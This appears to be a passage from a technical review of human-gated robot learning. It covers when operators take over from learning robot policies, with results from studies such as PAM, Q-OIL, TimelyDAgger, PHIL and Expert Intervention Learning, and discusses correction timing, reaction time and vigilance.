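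To judge what the participants saw, the researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and estimated its values. Q* is the value of an action, and V*(s) is the value of state s. Reward came only at success and lost 1% of its value with each step of delay, so V* is lower in states more steps from the goal. A state 51 steps from success has a value of about 0.60, and one 82 steps away has a value of about 0.44.

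Teegavarapu and colleagues found that participants tended to take over after V*, the value of the best available action, had plateaued or dropped. The ratio of the value of the robot's action to V* was nearly the same whether or not participants intervened, which suggests that they were not reacting to bad actions. The change in V* over the preceding steps distinguished the two cases much better.

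They turned this finding into a progress-aware model, or PAM:

P(takeover at time t) = α if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise

The best fit to the human data had a window of k = 9 steps and a threshold of δ = −0.158, with α = 0.599 and β = 0.377. Because δ is negative, a robot that merely stands still does not cross the threshold, which complicates the description of takeovers as a response to stalled progress. Its value has to fall substantially within nine steps, for example from 0.60 to 0.44, a loss of about 31 steps of progress. Dropping an object could have this effect. Even then, a takeover becomes only about 1.6 times as likely in the fitted model.

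The model still predicted takeovers better than the alternatives did:

| Model of the operator | Predicted interventions that were real | Real interventions that the model predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the participants' overall rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Quality of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Progress over recent steps (PAM) | 17.5% | 60.6% |

PAM roughly doubled the precision of random guessing, but more than four in five of its predictions were false alarms. The action-quality model also did better than chance, so the quality of the robot's actions at a given moment helps somewhat in predicting takeovers. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe both the tuning data and the test data as held out, and if the two overlap, the scores overstate PAM's performance.

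The corrections were often poor. Depending on the participant, the human's action had a higher Q* than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, where chance would give 50%. The researchers also estimated that the task would take an average of 3.16 times as many steps after a corrective action as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times as many after an action from an ordinary demonstration. In 30.1% of interventions, the robot ended up further from success than when the human took over.

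These figures depend on a learned reference policy, which has its own way of doing each task. A participant who grasps an object from the left may score badly if the reference policy grasps it from the right, even though both approaches work. Teegavarapu and colleagues found this kind of mismatch between the corrections and the robot's final policies. The mismatch could make the corrections look worse than they were, but it is also a problem for an algorithm that imitates them.

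### Ranking algorithms with simulated operators

A simulated operator can be useful without predicting every takeover. It may be enough that algorithms which work well with it also work well with people. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this by having four participants supervise six learning algorithms on two simulated tasks, in 48 runs. The algorithms included HG-DAgger, RLIF and several methods that combine reinforcement learning with corrections. The researchers ranked the algorithms by final success rate, then repeated the ranking with three simulated operators. One followed PAM, one responded to the quality of the current action and one intervened at random. All three gave similarly imperfect corrections, so they differed mainly in when they intervened.

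PAM reproduced the human ranking exactly (rank correlation 1.0). The other two operators matched it less closely and would have led to different conclusions. HG-DAgger did relatively well with the operator that judged current actions, and HIL, a reinforcement-learning method that adds human corrections to its training data, did better with random timing.

Six algorithms can be in 720 different orders, so the exact match is unlikely to be pure luck. But each algorithm's place in the human ranking depends on only eight runs, so a few different outcomes could have swapped neighbouring algorithms. Three of the six are also closely related, since two are versions of Q-OIL and the third is identical to Q-OIL with one parameter set to zero. Rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps between algorithms, so PAM could match the order while giving quite different success rates. The test supports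 using PAM to compare similar algorithms on similar tasks, but it does not establish that people decide by the same rule.

### The Q-OIL algorithm

Because the corrections were often poor, Teegavarapu and colleagues designed an algorithm that treats them as suggestions about what to explore. Q-OIL (Q-Optimistic Intervention Learning) adds a small bonus b to the reward for every step under human control. It learns two estimates of action value, called critics, by moving each one towards a target:

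Task critic: r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Optimistic critic: r + bonus + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Here r is the task reward, γ is the discount factor, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The policy chooses actions to which the optimistic critic gives high values. A small additional term trains the policy to imitate the human's actions.

With a single critic, the bonus for human help would also raise the value of states just before a takeover, because those states lead to the bonus. The robot could then learn to get stuck. In Q-OIL, both critics use the task critic to estimate future value, so the bonus raises the value of only the corrected steps. As takeovers become rare, those steps make up less of the data and the bonus loses its influence.

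On three tasks with a real arm and one operator, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of competing methods, with almost 30% less human effort. Teegavarapu and colleagues also used it to improve a pretrained VLA on two tasks for a two-armed robot. After training with Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 trials, while with the best competing method it never succeeded. That training took 17 takeovers with Q-OIL and 36 with the other method. On a pouring task, the robot succeeded in 7 of 10 trials with Q-OIL and 3 of 10 with the competing method.

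Q-OIL's advantage depends on the quality of the corrections. Its lead was largest with the weakest operators, and HG-DAgger was competitive when a perfect simulated operator supplied the corrections.

### Which movements prompt a correction

The robot in the Q-OIL study was still learning by trial and error, so it gave operators different cues from a robot that moves smoothly towards the wrong place. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people who supervised an arm placing coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 placements. The arm followed planned paths, some of which led to the wrong hole or missed the holes, and people corrected it by moving the gripper by hand.

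The researchers trained a transformer, a neural network suited to sequences, to predict whether and when the first correction would come. Its inputs were seven measurements of the arm's motion, including its distance from the goal, how directly it was heading there and how efficient its path was. The transformer predicted corrections better than a second network given only path efficiency, the measure earlier models commonly rely on.

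Wang and colleagues then removed one measurement at a time, and no single removal made the predictions drastically worse. Leaving out the arm's heading relative to the goal did worsen predictions when the data covered corrections in the first 80 or 90% of the path. Most predictions improved without the arm's distance from the goal.

That last result doesn't necessarily conflict with Q-OIL's emphasis on progress, because progress is a change over time and distance only describes where the arm is. The arm's heading, which did help, is closer to a measure of progress. Wang and colleagues conclude that people respond to the history of a movement as well as its current state, which agrees with Q-OIL. However, their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of history, because both networks received the whole sequence.

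Many people waited until the arm had nearly finished its path before correcting it. Corrections made before 70% of the path made up only 6.5% of the data, so the researchers did not analyse cut-offs earlier than that.

The timing of a correction also gave some information about its purpose. Wang and colleagues tried to infer the intended hole from where a person first gripped the arm and which way they began to push. Adding the time of the correction improved the estimate if the data excluded corrections in the last 10% of the path, but made it worse otherwise. Timing added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the gripper very close to the goal.

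### How a robot's record changes the operator's standards

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that people gave a reliable robot less leeway than an unreliable one, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The study used the same shape-placing task with 60 participants in six groups of 10. Without correction, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of placements for half of the groups and in 25% for the others.

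The groups also saw different styles of motion. Predictable motion took a short, efficient path. Legible motion exaggerated the path to reveal the destination early, and illegible motion first headed towards other holes. The participants believed the robot was learning from their corrections, but it was following a fixed plan.

| Measure | Reliable robot | Unreliable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Time before correction, legible motion | 13.6 s | 14.8 s |
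| Path remaining at correction, legible motion | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Time before correction, predictable motion | 13.5 s | 14.3 s |
| Path remaining at correction, predictable motion | 14.2% | 4.6% |
| Failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |

People corrected the reliable robot earlier and missed fewer of its failures, but they also interrupted more movements that would have succeeded. Wang and colleagues suggest that a good record raises expectations, so people react to small signs of trouble, whereas they wait to correct an unreliable robot until it is clearly about to fail. Workload could also have contributed, because every correction took physical effort and the unreliable robot failed in 48 of 64 placements, compared with 16 for the reliable one.

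Legible motion had no measurable effect on how accurately people judged whether a correction was needed. The timing results come from many trials, but they are less certain than they appear because the analysis treated repeated corrections by the same person as independent.

Each participant in this experiment supervised a robot with a fixed level of competence, but in human-gated training the policy usually improves from round to round. If an operator's expectations rise with it, they may tolerate a crooked grasp in the first round and interrupt a similar one in the fifth. The permitted set would then shrink during training, which none of the four models allows for.

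### Waiting for the robot to recover

Experience with a particular robot can make people more patient. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by setting a waypoint for the robot to drive to. Everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened, so differences in timing came from the participants.

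The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. One intermediate participant described waiting 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself.

Jiang and colleagues then simulated what would have happened after each intervention. Help from intermediate and experienced participants led the robot to explore more ground than it did alone, while help from novices made no significant difference. In one tunnel, the robot did better without help. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced group's 6.8, so confidence was a poor guide to whose interventions were useful. The experienced group's results are tentative because it had only five people.

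Waiting like this does not fit a rule that reacts to a single bad action. PAM's window could in principle represent it, but the right length depends on the robot. A window of nine steps, fitted to simulated tabletop tasks, may be far too short for a vehicle that needs 20 seconds to back away from a wall.

Operators may follow instructions about when to take over rather than their inclinations. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) gives its operator a written procedure because the timing of interventions affected how well training converged. The operator completes the task for the robot in the first three to five episodes. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, the operator leaves it alone until time runs out. If the same deviation happens twice in the same place, the operator steps in early the next time. After five failures in a row, the operator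 demonstrates the whole task.

Someone who follows this procedure will watch an obvious failure without touching the controls. The Q-OIL participants were also trained in an intervention protocol, and they took over when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress. Some of the link between takeovers and progress may therefore come from how the study defined their job.

### Reaction time and attention

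An operator who has decided to step in still needs time to do it. The best measurements come from research on automated cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases from the literature, in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. The average was 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported by car manufacturers.

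After taking hold of the controls, an operator may still need time to regain control. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the vehicle. The slowest needed 21.2 seconds to regain control.

At the speeds in HG-DAgger's threshold test, a car covers about 5 metres in 1.14 seconds and 12 to 16 metres, roughly half the gap between obstacles, in 3.12 seconds. The operator can therefore take control well past the state that prompted the decision, which affects what the robot learns.

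Many driving experiments also make the task easier by alerting the driver. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* covers failures that the driver must notice without a warning. Human-gated robot training normally gives no warning either, so an operator's response time includes the time to detect a problem as well as the time to act on it.

People tend to get worse at detecting events during long periods of monitoring. *Underload on the Road*, a study of partially automated driving, reviews evidence that people miss rare events more often as a session goes on. Most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which target detection fell by 15% within 30 minutes on a monotonous task. The problem is worse when the task demands little and the events are rare.

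Human-gated training moves towards these conditions as the policy improves. In late rounds, an operator may watch many successful rollouts before anything goes wrong. HG-DAgger's risk threshold depends on these late takeovers, so a drowsy operator could distort it. However, in the 2025 shape-placing experiment by Wang and colleagues, participants missed more necessary corrections in the first half of the session than in the second. They were still getting used to the robot at the start, and even the reliable robot failed in a quarter of its placements, often enough to keep them occupied.

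## What early and late takeovers teach the robot

Teegavarapu and colleagues found that operators tend to take over after a robot has lost progress. Operators then need time to gain control, and HG-DAgger stores nothing until they have it. The timing of the takeover therefore determines whether the next policy learns from the start of a mistake or only from what follows it.

### Two meanings of "early"

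A takeover can be early relative to the robot's error or early relative to the task. Suppose a robot reliably opens a drawer but then fumbles the grasp, about 20 seconds into the task. An operator who takes over at 19 seconds is early relative to the error, even though the drawer is already open. One who takes over at 2 seconds is also early relative to the task, and spends the next 17 seconds demonstrating how to open a drawer, which the robot could already do. One who waits until 25 seconds, when the object is on the floor, is late relative to the error, no matter how much of the task remains.

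In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek measure delay by how much error builds up before the takeover, and their experiment favours early takeovers. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compare takeovers at fixed steps counted from the start of the task, and their experiment favours waiting. The results do not contradict each other, because "early" means that little error has built up in the first experiment and that few steps have passed in the second.

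### A drifting vehicle

In a hypothetical example, a vehicle's policy lets it drift from the centre of its lane at 0.2 metres per second. The operator takes over and immediately steers it back to the centre at 0.3 metres per second, while the software stores 10 labels per second.

| Distance from centre at takeover | Drift before takeover | Time to return | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 1.5 s | 1 s | 10 |
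| 1.2 m | 6 s | 4 s | 40 |

The late takeover yields four times as many labels, and some cover small distances because the vehicle passes through 0.3 metres on its way back. But it is already heading inward there, so the label just shows the policy how to continue the return. Only the early takeover produces a label for a vehicle that is 0.3 metres off centre and still heading outward. A policy trained on the late data has an example of turning back at 1.2 metres, but it must extrapolate to choose an action when heading outward at 0.3 metres. If it extrapolates badly, the vehicle will keep swinging out to 1.2 metres and back.

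This gap depends on what the policy observes. A policy that received only the car's distance from the centre could not distinguish drifting outward from returning, so it would steer inward in both cases, as it had learned to do during returns. The policy that Kelly and colleagues trained received the car's heading, which a camera image usually shows too.

Even the early takeover provides no labels for the first 1.5 seconds of drift. It teaches the policy to stop a small drift, but the policy still depends on the original demonstrations to drive straight. The late takeover covers distances from 0.3 to 1.2 metres off course, which the early one never reaches. Only the late data therefore contain anything similar to a gust of wind pushing the vehicle a metre off course.

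The number of labels is therefore a poor measure of what a takeover teaches. A dataset of 40 labels could contain four early takeovers, each showing the operator turning the robot back from an outward drift, or a single late one.

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a more formal example of the same problem. A robot can turn left or right at a junction. Turning right is fine, while turning left leads to a second junction, where the operator always takes over and turns left. One policy turns left at the first junction and copies the operator at the second, so it makes no imitation errors on the intervention data, yet it needs help on every run. Another policy turns right at the first junction and never needs help. Its imitation error is also zero, so training HG-DAgger on the interventions alone would not favor it over the first policy. The full algorithm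 also trains on demonstrations, which would normally show the right turn, so it can avoid this failure.

Tests on a real one-tenth-scale car showed some of the expected behaviour. HG-DAgger learned to take a right-hand corner without collisions after 223 steps of human control, but it still weaved, and its steering was nearly twice as jerky as the human's (0.0217 against 0.0114). Spencer and colleagues attribute this to training data that consisted mostly of abrupt recoveries. Their own method, which also learns from the periods when the operator doesn't intervene, needed 311 steps of human control, but its jerkiness was only 0.0135.

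### The cost of delay

Zhu, Meger and Dudek ran the most direct test of delay on a simulated humanoid. A person could not realistically control its many joints, so they used a trained expert policy as the operator. At each step, they measured the squared difference between the learner's action and the expert's. The expert took over once the accumulated error passed a threshold, so a higher threshold meant a longer delay.

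They then trained HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size:

| Takeover delay | Reward | Standard deviation | Terminations (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 | 194 | 2.14 |
| Average | 3,714 | 310 | 4.33 |
| High | 3,343 | 323 | 6.69 |

High delay cut the reward by a fifth and tripled the termination figure. Delay also exposes the learner to more varied states, which might make it more robust, but in this experiment any such benefit was smaller than the loss.

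The datasets were the same size, so the low-delay dataset's advantage did not come from having more labels. But if early interventions were also shorter, as in the drift example, that dataset would have contained more of them, and some of its advantage could come from covering a greater variety of mistakes.

Delay is also riskier for a humanoid than for many other robots, because a small loss of balance quickly becomes a fall. A robot arm that has moved slightly past a cup can usually wait for help. Unlike a human operator, the simulated expert could judge the learner's error exactly and control the humanoid well.

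Late takeovers may slow learning more than they limit the final result. Zhu, Meger and Dudek note that with more interventions, all the methods they tested could approach the expert's performance on the humanoid. A policy that learns only to turn back at 1.2 metres will drift again in the next round, which gives the operator another chance to take over sooner but requires extra rounds and supervision.

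The same researchers used human operators for their simulated driving tasks, and the operators took over late without being encouraged to. Sometimes the operator took control when a crash was already unavoidable, so the recorded commands did not show a successful rescue.

### Rescues at the point of failure

The last chance to rescue a robot can pass before anything looks seriously wrong. *RESCUE* (2026) looked for that moment by restarting 66 failed rollouts of a VLA in simulation from points saved along the way. When the policy continued from these points, only 14 of the failures had any point that met the criterion for being recoverable. The last such point came at a median of step 44 in episodes of up to 220 steps. When the robot later dropped an object, the last recoverable point came a median of 34 steps before the drop.

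A scripted recovery manoeuvre increased the number of recoverable failures from 14 to 33. Among the 13 failures recoverable both with and without it, the manoeuvre moved the last recoverable point later by a median of 40 steps. The last recoverable point therefore depends on who or what attempts the rescue.

A skilled person who takes over at or just after the point of failure can often still complete the task. One operator did so in 88.8% of attempts in *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers let a π0.5 policy fail at simulated tasks, such as putting a mug on a shelf. For each failure, an annotator marked the interval in which it began, aiming for 10 to 40 frames, or half a second to two seconds. The operator then took over from ten frames within that interval and tried to finish the task each time. The frames were chosen at random, so the operator's judgement did not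 determine the timing.

The researchers retrained copies of the policy on different data, using the same number of training updates for each. They tested the copies starting from 240 failures that were not in the training data, covering the three easiest difficulty levels, and from normal starting positions at all five levels.

| Training data | Success from failures | Success from normal starts |
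|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.2% | 43.9% |
| Original demonstrations only | 22.5% | 46.2% |
| Recoveries only | 51.9% | 14.0% |
| Equal mix of the two | 45.3% | 27.5% |

Recoveries taught the robot something that more training on demonstrations did not. Compared with that extra training, they raised success at setting two books upright from 13% to 86%, but they did not help with putting a bottle in a rack and closing a drawer.

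The success rate from normal starts dropped partly because the policy moved more slowly. The operator used a SpaceMouse, which produced slower movements than those in the demonstrations, and the policy copied this slower pace. Of its 61 successes from normal starts, 59 took more than 1.1 times as long as an average demonstration of the easiest version of the task. Many other attempts ran out of time. Li and colleagues therefore do not attribute the whole drop to forgetting.

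Mixing in demonstrations preserved more of the original ability, but this also depended on the time allowed. With a limit of 1.1 times the average demonstration time, the policy trained on the mixture succeeded 2.7% of the time, compared with 33.6% for the original policy. Apparently, an operator's slow corrections can make the robot slower throughout the task.

FailPoint-X supports the case for recovery data, but it used only one operator and one training run per method. It did not compare earlier and later takeovers, so it does not show whether taking over a few seconds sooner would have taught the robot more.

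### Takeovers before the difficult part

An operator who takes over long before the error wastes effort on things the policy can already do. Zhao and colleagues measured this with a simulated robot that opens a drawer, grasps an object and places it. They gave the object a different pose than in the training data, so the robot mainly needed help with the grasp. A program took over at one of six fixed steps and completed the task.

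Each dataset contained the same number of expert actions. After retraining, the policy succeeded 42% of the time with data from immediate takeovers and 78% with data from takeovers at step 80. Waiting let the robot complete the part it knew, so more of the expert data covered the grasp. This does not mean that an operator should wait until the grasp has failed.

To compare datasets without retraining a policy, Zhao and colleagues propose the Target-Aligned Supervision Ratio, or TASR:

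TASR = relevant expert actions / all expert actions kept

An action counts as relevant if it belongs to the part of the task the policy needs to learn and stays close to a successful reference trajectory. The researchers mark that part on the reference by hand, then align each recorded correction with it, allowing for differences in speed.

Suppose an episode needs 80 steps to open the drawer, 40 to grasp the object and 80 to place it. Only the grasp is new to the policy, and the dataset has room for 1,200 expert actions.

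| Takeover | Expert actions per episode | Relevant actions per episode | TASR | Relevant actions in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 40 | 20% | 240 |
| Just before the grasp | 120 | 40 | 33% | 400 |
| Halfway through the grasp | 100 | 20 | 20% | 240 |

The third row assumes that the expert can continue the grasp from where the robot left off. If the robot has already knocked the object away, the expert needs extra actions to reach it again. These actions lower the ratio further because they differ from the reference, so TASR penalizes recovery even when the robot would benefit from learning it.

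Across 15 combinations of task and VLA, the average rank correlation between TASR and the retrained policy's success was 0.72. Each correlation compares only four methods, so the individual values are imprecise. Calculating the ratio also requires knowing which part of the task the policy lacks. The researchers knew this because they created the difficulty themselves, but an operator with a new policy may not know.

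The full TimelyDAgger method is robot-gated. It monitors the signals that pass from a VLA's vision-language network to the component that generates actions, and requests help when they differ too much from those in successful demonstrations. It then adjusts this threshold after each takeover using two clues:

- If the expert begins by reversing the robot's last movement, the takeover probably came too late, so the threshold goes down.
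- If there is no such reversal and the policy would have chosen nearly the same actions as the expert, the takeover probably came too early, so the threshold goes up.

The update multiplies the threshold by exp(−β) after a late takeover and by exp(β) after an early one. With β at 0.1, each update changes the threshold by about 10%. On the two tasks where Zhao and colleagues tested the adjustment separately, it improved both TASR and the success of the retrained policy.

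TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate in 13 of the 15 comparisons. It averaged 70%, against 49% for complete demonstrations, 52% for an earlier automatic trigger called Diff-DAgger and 47% for a baseline that the paper calls human-gated. In the simulations, a program replaced the human operator in that baseline and took over when a fixed rule detected a failure. The comparison therefore shows the weakness of waiting for a particular sign of failure, but not when human operators would have taken over.

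That failure-triggered rule did worse than complete demonstrations in 12 of the 15 settings. This fits the idea that late takeovers can miss the behaviour the robot most needs to learn, but the program's corrections may also have differed from a person's.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the methods on a real robot that picked up a cable, passed it between grippers and plugged it into a board in an unfamiliar position. TimelyDAgger did best at both test positions, followed by human-gated correction and then complete demonstrations. Human-gated corrections often came after the connector was misaligned, so the expert first had to realign it. The results come from selected runs of 30 consecutive trials per method, so the exact differences are less reliable.

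### Strict and lenient operators

A simulation by Spencer and colleagues suggests that interrupting every imperfection goes too far, even if delay is harmful. Their expert controlled a small car and assigned a cost to each of its possible actions. It took over when the cost of the learner's action exceeded a threshold and handed control back when the cost fell below it. The researchers tried thresholds from −1, for a strict expert, to 1, for a lenient one, and compared the learners after 200 time steps.

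The best threshold lay between the extremes. A very strict expert keeps control most of the time, so the method resembles behavioural cloning. The expert must provide many labels, and the learner has little chance to reach the unusual states that corrections should cover. A very lenient expert lets the learner make many kinds of mistakes but rarely shows it how to do better.

The humanoid experiment, in which the lowest delay did best, did not include an expert as strict as this, and it gave every learner the same amount of expert data. In the driving simulation, the amount of expert data varied with the threshold, so the result also reflects how much effort the expert spent. A stricter expert also kept control for longer, because the threshold governed the handback as well as the takeover. The threshold sweep therefore does not isolate the effect of taking over sooner.

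Spencer and colleagues ran this sweep with their own learning method, so the best threshold for HG-DAgger could differ. An operator also cannot set a numerical threshold, so the experiment supports only the general advice to tolerate harmless imperfections.

Consistency may matter as well as strictness. In a car-racing game, Spencer and colleagues used a neural network expert that often scored situations that looked alike very differently. Both their method and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first but then stopped improving. The researchers attribute this to the inconsistent expert, though they did not run the same test with a consistent one. An operator who lets a crooked grasp continue in one rollout but interrupts it in the next could cause similar trouble for methods that learn from the timing of takeovers.

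### Takeovers before an error

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), a system that shows operators the robot's next movements. The operator wears a headset that displays the gripper's planned path in the real workspace, including when it will open and close. In one test, the preview showed the gripper moving towards a pot without first picking up a carrot, so the operator could take over before the robot made that movement.

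The policy plans 30 actions at a time, at 20 actions per second, and updates the plan every 10 actions. The operator therefore sees up to 1.5 seconds ahead, with a new preview every half second. Even 1.5 seconds is less than the 2.72-second average takeover time in the driving literature, although an operator who is already watching the preview and holding the controller may react faster. A preview of the gripper's path also can't show every error, since the path may look correct when the object is about to slip.

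PHIL continues to run the policy while the operator has control. At each update, it records the actions the policy proposes, A⁻, and the next 30 actions the robot executes from the same state, A⁺. When the operator releases the controls, PHIL assumes that they accepted the last proposal and does not use that proposal as a negative example.

The training objective combines imitation of the original demonstrations with a preference for the corrections:

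Preference loss = −log σ(β · [ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)])

Here ℓ is the policy's imitation loss, which is low for actions the policy reproduces well. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the difference between the two losses counts. If β is 1 and the imitation loss is 0.2 for the rejected proposal and 0.9 for the correction, the preference loss is about 1.10. If training reverses the two values, the preference loss falls to about 0.40. The policy therefore learns to make the correction more likely relative to its own proposal.

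Jiang and colleagues tested PHIL on four real tasks: picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot in a pot and putting a lemon in a drawer. They collected five correction episodes for each condition. For a policy trained from scratch on a few demonstrations, the average success rate was 70.3% with PHIL and 44.0% with HG-DAgger. For a pretrained VLA on three of the tasks, the average was 76.9% with PHIL and 57.8% with HG-DAgger.

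Those comparisons varied both the timing of the takeovers and the learning method. To separate their effects, the researchers trained both methods on both kinds of correction, using the smallest set of demonstrations for each task. The operator made reactive corrections by watching the robot without a headset and stepping in when an error occurred or seemed likely, and made proactive corrections using the preview. Each task result below comes from 25 trials.

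| Training method and corrections | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 36% | 24% | 4% | 0% | 16% |
| HG-DAgger, reactive | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| HG-DAgger, proactive | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| PHIL, reactive | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
| PHIL, proactive | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 54% |

Earlier takeovers made little overall difference to HG-DAgger. They helped on two tasks, hurt on one and had no effect on the fourth. PHIL did better with proactive data on all four tasks, but when both methods used reactive data, it did no better than HG-DAgger and sometimes worse. Its advantage came from combining the early corrections with the rejected proposals.

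One reason may be that in a proactive pair, where the robot has not yet gone wrong, the correction shows a better way to continue the task. After an error, the correction may begin by backing away, in which case the policy learns to prefer that to its original plan. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment does not test it directly.

The robots also behaved differently even when they succeeded. Jiang and colleagues examined 120 successful episodes from policies trained with HG-DAgger on reactive corrections and 120 from policies trained on proactive ones. They counted recovery movements that the robot made when nothing had gone wrong, which it might have learned by copying the start of a rescue. The reactive group made 214 of these movements and the proactive group made 21. Corrections made up a similar share of the training data in most of these settings, so their quantity was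 not the main reason for the difference.

A late correction can be useful after an error but harmful during normal operation, partly because the policy has to recognise when the recovery applies. If its observations don't clearly distinguish a failed grasp from a good one, it may release an object it has already picked up.

### Combining early and late takeovers

Recovery examples are still useful, because no operator can anticipate every mistake. Objects slip, people bump into things and sensors give bad readings. Hu and colleagues deliberately record recoveries in their RaC protocol for this reason.

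Jiang and colleagues also trained HG-DAgger on a mixture of two proactive and three reactive episodes. Its average success rate was 52%, compared with 37% for reactive corrections alone and 40% for proactive ones alone. That is close to the 54% achieved by PHIL, which also uses preference training. Most of the gain came from the lemon task, where the mixture produced 15 successes in 25 trials, compared with 9 for proactive data and 5 for reactive data. On the other tasks, the mixture beat the better of the two single types by only one or two successes, so its advantage needs confirmation.

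When PHIL learned from the same mixture, its average success fell to 12%, below the original policy's 16%, and it never completed the carrot task. The researchers do not establish why. Methods that learn from comparisons may be more sensitive than behavioural cloning to corrections that show different responses in similar situations. In any case, a team deciding when to take over has to consider how the policy will learn from those takeovers.

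For ordinary HG-DAgger, the evidence favours letting the robot perform the parts it has mastered and taking over when it starts to go off course. Some later takeovers can then teach recovery, if enough normal demonstrations remain in the data. The only mixture tested had three late episodes for every two early ones, and that ratio may not suit every robot.

Safety limits how much data an operator can collect from late takeovers. Letting a robot fold a towel badly wastes a little time, but letting a car approach a wall risks damage or injury. Simulation can supply some of the missing recoveries, as FailPoint-X did by restarting the same failure ten times. On a real robot, the operator may have only one chance to step in and should do so while there is still time to prevent harm.

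## What it means when the operator does not take over

An operator who steps in only when necessary leaves the policy in control for most of each rollout, and for more of it as the policy improves. HG-DAgger discards the data from these stretches. But the operator was watching and chose not to act, and several algorithms try to learn from that choice.

### Four uses for the same recording

If a robot arm carries a cup to a shelf by a needlessly long route and the operator watches without taking over, an algorithm that discards the recording of that run learns nothing from it.

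An algorithm could instead treat the recording as a human demonstration and imitate it. The policy already produces these actions, so copying them mostly preserves its current behavior. That may keep it from losing existing skills as corrections accumulate, but it also trains the policy to take the long route.

A more cautious way to interpret the lack of a takeover is as implicit approval, meaning that the operator found the behaviour acceptable, whether or not they would have done the same. If the robot took a long route and the operator did not take over, the policy may then keep that route or switch to a shorter one.

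The remaining option is to score the recording by another measure, such as how long the robot took. The long route then counts against the policy even though the operator did not take over.

### Expert Intervention Learning

In Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), Spencer and colleagues treat the operator's decision not to take over as implicit approval. They assume that the operator considers some state-action pairs good enough and leaves the robot alone while it stays within that set. They also assume that the operator takes over as soon as the robot leaves the set and brings it back.

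EIL learns a score Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The score is a cost, so lower is better, and the policy always picks the action with the lowest score. Unlike the action values in reinforcement learning, it does not predict future reward. A threshold B separates acceptable scores from bad ones. Training then works as follows:

1. Run the current policy, and record both its actions and any intervention that follows.
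2. Label the robot's steps "good enough", except for those in a short window before the takeover.
3. Label the steps in this pre-takeover window "bad". The first part of the intervention can get this label too, if the human needed time to get out of trouble.
4. Label every step under human control as an action to copy.
5. Add the new steps to the earlier data, retrain the score and start the next round. After the last round, keep the policy that does best in validation.

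Each label sets a condition on the score, and the loss measures how far the score is from meeting it:

| Label | Condition | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough | Q(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
| Bad | Q(s, a) > B | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
| Human action | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ | Sum over a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) |

The total loss is the first two terms plus λ times the third, where λ sets the weight given to copying the human. Spencer and colleagues used B = 0 and λ = 1.

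With these settings, a good-enough action that scores 0.4 adds 0.4 to the loss, so training lowers its score. Once the score reaches 0, the action adds nothing. A bad action that scores −0.3 adds 0.3. If the human steered left in a state where left scores 0.1, straight on scores −0.2 and right scores 0.5, the loss is 0.3 because straight on scores 0.3 lower than left. Steering right adds nothing because its higher score already makes it worse than left.

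The policy never has to repeat a good-enough action, since it can choose another with a lower score. However, all three losses are zero if every action scores exactly B, so training needs a margin or some other way to rule out that useless solution.

Choosing how many steps before a takeover to label as bad means guessing when the trouble began. Spencer and colleagues chose the last 15 steps because the controller of their small robot car planned 15 steps ahead, or about 3 metres. They reasoned that the car usually reached a bad state after planning to go there for about that long. They thought the driver's reaction time mattered much less because it was usually far shorter.

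### The robot-car test

The car chose among 64 short manoeuvres, scoring each by a weighted sum of a few features, including the distance to the nearest obstacle and the sharpness of the turn. Every method started with the same very poor weights and one example drive. Training ran for 24 rounds of up to 70 steps at a sharp right-hand corner.

| Method | Human-labelled steps until collision-free | All steps until collision-free | Final jerkiness | Mean distance from obstacles |
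|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Over 1,680 | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

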